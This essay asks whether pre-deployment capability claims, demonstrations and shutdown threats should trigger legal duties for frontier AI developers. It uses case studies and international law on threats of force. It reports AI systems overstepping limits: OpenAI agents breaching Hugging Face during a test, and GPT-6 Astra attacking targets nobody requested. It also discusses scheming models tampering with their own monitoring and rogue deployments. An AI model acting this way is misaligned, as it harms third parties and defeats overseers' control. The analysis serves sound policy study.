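# Should Threats and Capability Claims Before Deployment Trigger Duties for Frontier AI?

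## What happens to a frontier model before it is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and lawmakers usually identify them by how much computation was used to train them. Deployment ordinarily means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, although some statutes also count use inside the company. Most rules for frontier AI take effect at deployment. By then the model has usually existed for weeks or months. Its developer may already have announced that it can do something dangerous or staged a demonstration, and somebody may have threatened to switch it off. Whether these events should create legal duties depends in part on what can go wrong before release.

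### From training to general release

Training produces the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. At this stage only the researchers on the project can use it, and nobody outside the company needs to know it exists, but the weights are already worth stealing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, points out in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training is harder to undo than the steps that follow it. A company can end misuse through its public service or by its staff by cutting off access, but the weights are exposed to theft for as long as they exist. METR adds that a model could also act in harmful, unintended ways during training.

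The risk of theft alone is a weaker reason for early rules than it first appears. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) judge that a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one already publicly available, and possibly harder. They are more concerned that the thief would get a more capable model. If companies keep their best models to themselves, the gap between private and public capabilities widens, which makes the private models more attractive targets.

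Developers test a model's capabilities during and after training. They check whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies on such risks. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Company staff do much of the testing, and a few outsiders may join them. METR, for instance, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. To find out the most a model can do, developers also run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse. A dishonest employee with access to such a version has a more dangerous tool than any customer will get.

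The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that reliable testing before deployment has become harder, with models more often able to tell a test from real use. Testing can also do damage directly, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident and acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

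Internal deployment comes next, and most of the argument about early duties is about this stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, defines it as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The users may be the whole company, a few chosen teams or only the leadership, and other AI systems inside the company may use the model too. The model now does real work, such as writing code or running experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal systems can receive powers no customer would get, such as write access to experimental code and the ability to launch training runs.

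Outsiders see very little of this. A public product generates user reports, press coverage and independent research, but according to Kwon and Casper, information about internal use gets out only when the company chooses to share it. Internal use can last for months before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Stix and colleagues also cite an Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some models may never be released, so a rule that begins at release would never apply to them. Safe Superintelligence, for example, says that its one product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will keep its earlier models internal.

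Internal deployment does not always end when the public version is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines it by task, so a model counts if the developer uses it for work that shapes its own research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. This definition matters for drafting rules because a company can release a restricted model and keep an unrestricted version for its staff.

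Delaney and colleagues trace the danger at this stage to two sources, an insider with bad intentions and a model that takes harmful actions on its own. Either could sabotage the company's research, misuse the model for something like a large cyberattack, or copy the weights outside the company. There is some evidence on how close models are to doing such things on their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the agents in use could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running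 tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for some staff.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two larger scenarios. One is loss of control through automated AI research. A company uses its best model to build the next one, which then does the same job better, and human reviewers fall behind. If one of these models is "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it could tamper with its successors' training or with the monitoring meant to catch it. Stix and colleagues roughly calculate how fast this could happen. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, efficiency grows by a factor of 3^*t* after *t* years. If an internal model raises the annual factor to nine, the company needs only half a year to make what used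 to be a year's progress, because 9^0.5 = 3. Both the tripling and its persistence are assumptions made for illustration, not measurements.

Their other scenario does not require a model to misbehave. A company, or a few people within it, gains a large lead through internal AI research and uses it to accumulate economic and political power, or in the extreme case to attempt a coup. Outsiders might miss the warning signs because improving software doesn't require visibly building new data centres. Stix and colleagues present both scenarios as hypothetical, and in both the harm does not depend on the model being released.

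In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders, such as security firms or independent testers. Those partners could then misuse the model, and its existence is harder to keep quiet, though the public may learn of it only if the developer announces it. The line between this stage and internal use is blurry in practice. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, for example, groups internal staff and a limited number of external testers under "closed development".

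General release opens the model to everyone, and misuse by strangers becomes the main worry. The developer can monitor use and withdraw the service if it runs the model on machines it controls and sells access, but not if it publishes the weights. Partnership on AI warns that a developer that publishes the weights will in effect be unable to decommission the systems that others build with them.

### Claims, demonstrations and threats

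Three kinds of event can come before release, or before any harm, and raise the question of a duty.

A capability claim is a developer's statement that a model can or may be able to do something dangerous or strategically important. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said preliminary evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety policy.

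A capability demonstration goes further by showing what an unreleased model can do, through published results or a staged display. For example, a company that has no plan to release a model might invite journalists to watch it break into a purpose-built test network.

A shutdown threat is a statement that a model will stop running, or that someone will lose access to it, unless a demand is met. For example, a developer might tell a hospital group that its access will end on Friday unless it accepts new contract terms. A government might tell a developer to accept certain conditions or face an order to take its model offline. A rival state might threaten to disable the data centres running another country's model unless that country changes its policy. Threats to withdraw access arise mainly from limited release onwards, because someone must already have access to lose it. A threat to shut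 the model down altogether can come at any stage. Publishing the weights weakens both kinds of threat, since copies would keep running elsewhere.

### Duties and what triggers them

These events could trigger a legal duty to disclose (tell the public), a legal duty to notify (tell an authority, perhaps in confidence) or a legal limit (refrain from an act, or delay it). Some of these are much more burdensome than others. A confidential notice takes some staff time and reveals little to competitors, while a ban on further use of the model could set a company's work back by months. An event that justifies a notice may therefore be far from serious enough to justify a ban.

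A trigger is the event that brings a legal duty into force. The usual trigger is an act, the release of the model. Kwon and Casper trace this to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the risk comes from customers' use. That is sensible for cars and toys, and METR accepts the same logic for AI risks that come from malicious end users. Release is also a practical trigger because everyone can see it and date it. Starting internal deployment is an act too, but regulators cannot observe it for themselves.

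Other triggers depend on a property of the model, usually a measured capability. Under OpenAI's safety policy, which is a company commitment and not a law, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it. One that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release. A capability trigger follows the danger more closely than a release date does, but it depends on testing, and at present the developer largely decides when and how to test. Results can also be inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Lawmakers who use a property as the trigger have to decide whether a duty should apply when tests fail to rule out a danger.

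A statement can also trigger a duty. A capability claim is public and easy to date, and a regulator can confirm that the company made it without measuring anything. The drawback is that the duty depends on what the developer says rather than on what its model can do. A developer that exaggerates takes on a duty its model may not warrant, while a competitor with the same model that makes no such claim takes on none. A demonstration counts as a statement if the developer publishes it, though good enough results would also show that the model has the capability.

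When someone threatens to shut down a model, the trigger for duties is coercion. The model's capabilities matter less than the demand and how badly the other party would suffer without the model. An ordinary model that runs a country's benefit payments could give someone more leverage than a far more capable one that nobody relies on yet.

### The disagreement

Some people think duties that begin at release come too late, because a model can cause harm before then. METR's January 2025 essay makes this case most directly. It argues that thieves can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, and that testing just before release does little about any of these risks. Governments already require strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results. Kwon and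 Casper add that drug companies must submit trial protocols to the US regulator before testing begins. METR also argues that companies that develop powerful models in secret expose the public to risks it has not agreed to and cannot prepare for.

If models are dangerous while still inside the company, that supports duties tied to internal use or measured capability, but does not by itself support duties tied to what the company says. METR recommends earlier testing, better security and published policies, and says explicitly that responsible disclosure need not mean announcing capabilities at once. To support a duty triggered by a company's claim, we would also have to show that the claim is decent evidence of the danger and that outsiders have few better sources.

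Opponents of such duties argue that words and displays harm nobody, since a blog post about a model's hacking skills doesn't change those skills. Much of what outsiders know about internal models comes from developers' voluntary disclosures, so a duty triggered by those disclosures could leave everyone knowing less. Developers already have reasons to keep quiet. Charnock and colleagues list revealing research strategy to competitors, damaging their reputation and attracting regulators' attention, although they think developers can manage most of these risks by giving the public summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted third parties. METR's exercise with four companies shows how much outside scrutiny still depends on goodwill. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR admits to leaving out some unflattering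 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

Words may not be harmless. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a company shifting computing power to internal research could push its rivals to speed up their own. Shutdown threats are an even bigger problem for the "only words" position, because the hospital group in the example might sign the contract on Thursday, giving the developer what it wanted without switching anything off.

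## What have developers said and shown about unreleased models?

If developers' claims are to trigger duties, the accuracy of past claims matters. The record is short. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2, a text generator, because it thought people would misuse it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. That same year, OpenAI warned about the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it, and published hundreds of mathematics papers by a model it has not released.

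### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company claimed that the model could continue text on a topic of the user's choosing in realistic, coherent paragraphs. It also warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam, and it withheld the full version for that reason.

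OpenAI supported the first claim with benchmark results and sample texts. It picked the samples by hand and admitted that getting a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. OpenAI gave much less support for the prediction. It listed things that malicious users could do, pointed to existing online trolling and faked videos, and called its decision an experiment that it was not sure about.

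OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a much smaller version on the day of the announcement and larger ones in May and August. Partners in AI and security research could use the full version from May, and everyone else could from 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, covers the company's work with four research partners and its contacts with Congress and defence policymakers. OpenAI also urged governments to measure the progress of such systems, but it made the release decisions itself.

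OpenAI's partners did much of the testing of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next largest, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI treated the small gap as a reason to release the full version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

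So the claim about the model's abilities held up. The prediction of misuse had not come true by November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Those nine months were a limited test, because the public did not have the full model and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Still, a nearly as convincing version had been public since August, and other researchers had replicated the work. If misuse was going to come quickly, some should have been visible by November.

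Some people had doubted OpenAI's motives from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, presented a case for releasing the model and discussed the accusation that OpenAI wanted publicity. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

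### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a bolder and much more specific claim about Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also warned that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely.

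Anthropic used the model internally for six weeks before the announcement, starting on 24 February. It describes that use as heavy and says the tasks included coding and data generation. According to its *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's testing, early signs during training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. It then decided against general release, although its own safety policy did not require that. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted this decision with GPT-2, saying that OpenAI had acted out of general caution in 2019, whereas Anthropic could point to a particular danger.

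Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's technical evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they gave the model known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it for exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). It produced 181, whereas Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. They also described some previously unknown flaws that the model had found and maintainers had since fixed, including one that was 27 years old.

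Anthropic could show outsiders very little of the rest. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the company acknowledged that some of its claims were "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, it published cryptographic hashes of some of the reports it was withholding. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had that text in April. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, the hashes can't prove that the flaws are real or serious.

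Carlini and colleagues had human reviewers check the model's severity ratings, and the reviewers agreed exactly in 89% of 198 reports. The model did less well in a larger check, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May. Reviewers, most of them at six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The second sample is probably the better guide because it is nearly nine times as large, though the two may differ in other ways. Anthropic calculated that, at the 62.4% rate, its open-source scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, compared with the model's estimate of 6,202.

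Anthropic also said that it and its partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not back with details, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic's own figures support his point about patching, since maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic had already said that most reports were recent and that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. This plausibly explains the slow patching, but it does not address Schneier's objection about verification.

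About 50 organisations had access at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and many had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free usage, after which participants would pay, so it had some commercial interest in the claim. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. On 6 October it moved existing members into a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

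Anthropic said from the beginning that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Claude Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, is a different model. A government order that month concerned Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, not Mythos Preview.

Governments were involved earlier than with GPT-2. Government bodies were among the outside testers before the model was announced, and Anthropic was already discussing its offensive and defensive uses with US officials at the time of the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June expansion followed several weeks of close work with the US government and others.

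### Independent tests of Mythos Preview

The most informative of the government tests came from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the model's results on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control of the network, and the institute estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

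The simulation was easier than a real attack in some important ways. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but said it could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, where it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts, not the industrial equipment.

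A month later the institute tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that it finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), identifies this stronger version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April. If that is right, the institute's first figures understated the capabilities of the model in use. A developer can have several versions of a model under one name, and a claim or test result may be true of only one of them.

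Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's claim and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find new flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but those organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

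Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main improvements were raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This supports a weaker claim than Anthropic made. It also doesn't support Schneier's flat denial that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, since fewer false alarms save a lot of human time.

Nobody has tested Anthropic's prediction about what would happen if everyone had Mythos Preview. Sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several tests and whose launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. That removes one argument against the prediction but doesn't confirm it. As with GPT-2, when a developer withholds a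 model because of what others might do with it, nobody can test whether the developer was right.

During the first weeks of internal use, people credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on these claims before they reached the public and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had looked or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Claims made in the first days of a model's use may need a lot of correction, even when they come from people with full access to it.

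### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first statement about Astra was much more tentative. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical cyber level. Reuters, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), reported that OpenAI had also paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, its first such confirmation for any model. It began the rollout two days later, 27 days after the first statement.

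A company that says it cannot rule something out commits itself to very little and would be hard to prove wrong. Here the stronger claim followed within 25 days, but OpenAI made both statements and applied a threshold it had written itself. The second statement confirms the first only in the sense that OpenAI finished its assessment and came to a firmer view.

Outsiders had little chance to check that view. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The version it began offering on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users, refuses advanced hacking requests. Using Astra therefore doesn't show ordinary customers whether the claim about it was true.

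The AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed such an attack on simulated targets that were outside the exercise and that nobody had asked it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

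These results support the claim that Astra is a capable attacker, but they don't show whether it meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. They also show that the model did things nobody had requested, a problem the word "Critical" does not convey. The institute reported the results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

Apart from this test, officials in September mostly focused on matters other than the claim about Astra. In the United States, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

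### The mathematics model

The last case is a demonstration more than a warning. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), it published 722 manuscripts by the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

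Mathematical claims are easier to check than hacking claims, because people can check the output without having the model. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Anyone can run that check, and publishing a proof doesn't help an attacker, so OpenAI didn't need anything like Anthropic's hashes. A human still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and specialists will have to check those by reading them.

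A regulator would want to know how much human help the model had, what the work cost, and how many failed attempts lie behind each success. Even a perfect proof doesn't show these things. To find them out, somebody outside OpenAI would need access to the model or its records. By 7 October the manuscripts had been public for only a day, too short a time for mathematicians to judge most of them or for governments to respond.

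### The four cases compared

| Model | First public claim | Outside checks | Days from first claim to release | State of the claim on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019: writes convincing text and invites misuse | Research partners, then anyone | 264 (full version) | Ability confirmed; no strong evidence of the predicted misuse by full release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026: finds and exploits serious flaws in major software | AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, security firms | 0 for partners; no general release planned | Large gain in exploiting flaws confirmed; gain in finding them unclear; effects of general release untested |
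| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026: may have reached the Critical cyber level | AI Security Institute | 27 | OpenAI confirmed the level; the UK test supports strong hacking ability but not the exact level |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026: a result on the Navier–Stokes equations | Computer checks of many later proofs | Not yet released | Too early to judge most of the results |

An authority that learned of these models only from the announcements would have had almost four weeks to act before the first customers got access to Astra. It would have had no such time with Mythos Preview, because some partners were already using the model.

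## When do words or displays count as a threat of force?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to announce about their models and when. Governments have made similar decisions about their weapons for much longer, and international law has needed rules on when a statement or display is wrongful in itself. The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the United Nations' 1945 founding treaty. It requires member states to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force." A threat can therefore break the law even if no attack follows. A government that gives in to a threat loses its freedom to decide, much as it would under attack.

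The Charter does not define a threat. Lawyers often cite the British scholar Ian Brownlie, who in 1963 described it as "an express or implied promise by a government of a resort to force" if another state does not accept its demands. In 1991 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, tried a looser definition that covered statements, displays of force and any other measures that would give a government good reason to believe that someone was seriously considering aggression against it. The Commission dropped the proposed offence in 1995 because it found it too vague.

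Brownlie's definition requires a demand, unlike the Commission's. This matters for AI because a government or company that describes a dangerous model usually isn't demanding anything. Under both definitions, the threat has to concern armed force. The settled reading of Article 2(4) excludes economic pressure, so a state that threatens sanctions or a trade embargo does not breach it, however much harm they would do.

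### What courts have decided

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua complained about military manoeuvres that the United States and its allies had held near its borders. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, was not satisfied that the manoeuvres amounted to an unlawful threat in the circumstances, and gave little explanation. The United States had objected to Nicaragua's military build-up, but the Court said that international law limits a state's arms only if that state has accepted a limit. The Court did find that the United States had broken the rule on force by arming and training rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government.

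In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the threat and use of force "stand together". As the Arms Control Association explains, if a use of force would violate Article 2(4), so does a threat to use it. For example, the Court said that a state may not threaten force to obtain territory, or to make another state follow or abandon a political or economic course. A state may threaten force that would be lawful, such as by warning that it will defend itself if attacked.

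The judges did not treat possessing nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat. They accepted that a state with such weapons may be ready to use them, and that deterrence works only if other states believe this. Whether a policy of deterrence is lawful depends on the use of force that the state has in mind. The judges could not agree on whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in the most extreme case, when its survival was at stake.

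Monique Cormier and Anna Hood, two scholars of international law, give another reason why most deterrence policies are lawful. In *‘All Options Are on the Table’* (2026), they argue that an unlawful threat must be aimed at a particular state, and most nuclear policies are addressed to the world at large. They add that a policy written in response to one rival might still count as a threat.

The clearest example of an unlawful threat comes from an oil dispute between Guyana and Suriname. Guyana had allowed the company CGX to explore in waters that Suriname also claimed. When CGX's vessels came to drill in June 2000, the Surinamese navy challenged them. According to International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention*, the vessels were reportedly given 12 hours to leave, otherwise "the consequences will be yours". The vessels left, and Suriname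 later described the navy's actions as ordinary law enforcement. In its *Award in the arbitration regarding the delimitation of the maritime boundary* (2007), published by the United Nations, the tribunal disagreed. It found that Suriname had unlawfully threatened military action but did not award Guyana compensation for the threat.

The Surinamese navy's order came from armed vessels during a live dispute, with a demand and a deadline, so the crew could infer a threat of force without any mention of weapons. The manoeuvres near Nicaragua involved much more military power, but came with no instruction nearly as clear.

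### Displays and denials

Displays without such an instruction are harder to judge. In 2016 the United States flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea and announced that it was responding to "recent provocative action by North Korea". Cormier and Hood consider this an unlawful threat. The announcement tied the flight to North Korea's nuclear test, and the North Korean government had reason to think that more tests might bring a nuclear attack. No court has ruled on the flight, and a court as cautious as the one in *Nicaragua* might well have disagreed.

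A government may also deny that its display is a threat. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it gathered between 100,000 and 190,000 soldiers in Crimea and Belarus, while insisting that it had no plans to invade and that where it put its forces was its own business. *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine* (Jankovic and Roeben, 2024) argues that the build-up was a threat, based on signs that an international fact-finding mission listed after the 2008 war in Georgia. A display becomes threatening if it is out of the ordinary, suspiciously timed, larger or more intense than before, close to the other state, arranged as a real attack would be, and easy to connect to a foreign policy message. Russia's forces had medical units and supply lines with them, which a routine exercise would hardly need.

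Ukraine's president was meanwhile urging the world not to panic, which would have seriously weakened the argument if a threat existed only when its target felt threatened. Jankovic and Roeben answer that other states can confirm a threat that the target has missed or chosen to play down. The International Law Commission had taken a similar view in its drafts, which relied on what an impartial outsider could verify. This test also protects a state from a nervous neighbour that treats routine military parades as threats.

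### Cyber weapons and the nuclear ban

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies the same rule to computer attacks. Under the manual, a state may not threaten a cyber operation that would be an unlawful use of force if carried out. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, so it isn't binding, but governments and lawyers consult it widely.

The experts considered a state that, at a time of high tension, rapidly develops the ability to launch huge cyberattacks on a rival. They concluded that acquiring the ability is not a threat, even though it makes the rival less safe. The state does make a threat if its leader announces that it will use the ability against that rival. Unlike Brownlie, the experts did not require the leader to demand anything. They disagreed about whether such an announcement is a threat when the state obviously lacks the means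 to carry it out.

States that want stricter rules can adopt them by treaty. Cormier and Hood include the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, among the agreements that ban threats to use these weapons. The ban applies in all circumstances, so a member cannot justify a threat as self-defence. The treaty bans possession in a separate clause, so its drafters did not have to argue that owning a bomb amounts to threatening someone with it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind the governments that could carry out such a threat.

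### A test with four parts

Someone who wants to know whether a statement or display is an unlawful threat of force can ask about four things:

- **A demand.** The state wants another state to do something, stop doing something or put up with something. It may leave the demand unspoken if the dispute makes it obvious.
- **A communicated intention.** The state lets an identifiable target know, in words or by its conduct, that it may use force.
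- **Credibility.** The target has good reason to believe that this might happen. Cormier and Hood describe the bar as fairly low. The state must have the means and show some commitment, but nobody has to prove that it would really have attacked.
- **Unlawfulness.** The force would be illegal if the state used it. Force is legal only if the UN Security Council has authorised it or the state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

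The demand is the most disputed of these. Cormier and Hood do not list it as a separate requirement, and the Tallinn experts rejected it. A government that announces it will destroy its neighbour's power stations next week, whatever the neighbour does, has surely made a threat in the ordinary sense. In practice, a demand still helps a lot because it shows outsiders what the display was for.

### When a state displays an AI cyber capability

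Suppose a government invites foreign diplomats to watch an unreleased AI model break into a replica of an electricity grid and shut it down. The diplomats may be worried, but the government has made no demand, identified no target and given no hint that it will attack anyone. Under the approach in *Nicaragua* and the *Tallinn Manual*, this display of capability is not a threat of force.

Small changes could turn the same display into a threat. The replica might copy the control software of one neighbour's grid. The government might hold the display the day before talks about a disputed border, and its foreign minister might advise the neighbour to think carefully about its position. Most of the signs from the Georgia mission would then be present, and the unstated demand would be easy to guess.

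The neighbour might find it hard to judge whether the model could do the same to a real grid. The AI Security Institute's first tests of Claude Mythos Preview left a similar doubt. But the neighbour does not legally have to wait for proof. An exaggerated claim can be a threat, just as an unloaded gun can, if the neighbour has good reason to believe that an attack might come. In that case, the government that staged the display gains little by explaining later that the model was less capable than it looked.

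What the model might do to the grid would also matter. A cyberattack generally counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack. Causing a long blackout that killed hospital patients would probably qualify, but stealing the grid operator's documents would not. Lawyers would disagree about a one-hour outage. A state that threatens an attack too minor to count as force does not break Article 2(4), but it may break the separate rule against coercive interference in other states' affairs.

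The Charter therefore has little to do with most of what a military does with AI in peacetime. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin's study of how international law treats preparation for war, concludes that the Charter's rules are ineffective at governing it, especially when it relies on new technology. Lubin accepts that massing forces on a border may be a threat. He worries about developers' design choices, such as the data they use to teach a drone to tell fighters from civilians, which may lead to unlawful killing years later. A rule about threats cannot cover these choices because they communicate nothing.

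### Threatening to sabotage a rival's data centre

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for threats against AI projects, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either side's nuclear attack would have led to its own ruin.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state builds it first and keeps control of it, that state may be able to develop weapons that leave its rivals defenceless. If it loses control, its rivals are still in danger. Either way, the rivals have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because the largest data centres are very hard to bury or shield from missiles, and insiders or hackers can get at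 the rest of the project. A state that expects its rivals to sabotage its project has less reason to race for dominance.

The means of sabotage form a ladder that starts with spying. States then secretly tamper with training data or model weights, and after that openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on. The next steps are missile strikes on the data centres and, finally, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want every power to know that the others are ready to climb this ladder, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also think the threat would give states leverage to demand inspections.

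A state that adopted MAIM would meet the first three parts of the test fairly easily. It would demand that its rival stop a project or admit inspectors. It would have to communicate the threat, since a secret threat deters nobody. And Hendrycks and colleagues say the means of sabotage already exist. If only one other country could build such a project, any claim by the state to be addressing the world at large, as most nuclear powers do, would be hard to believe.

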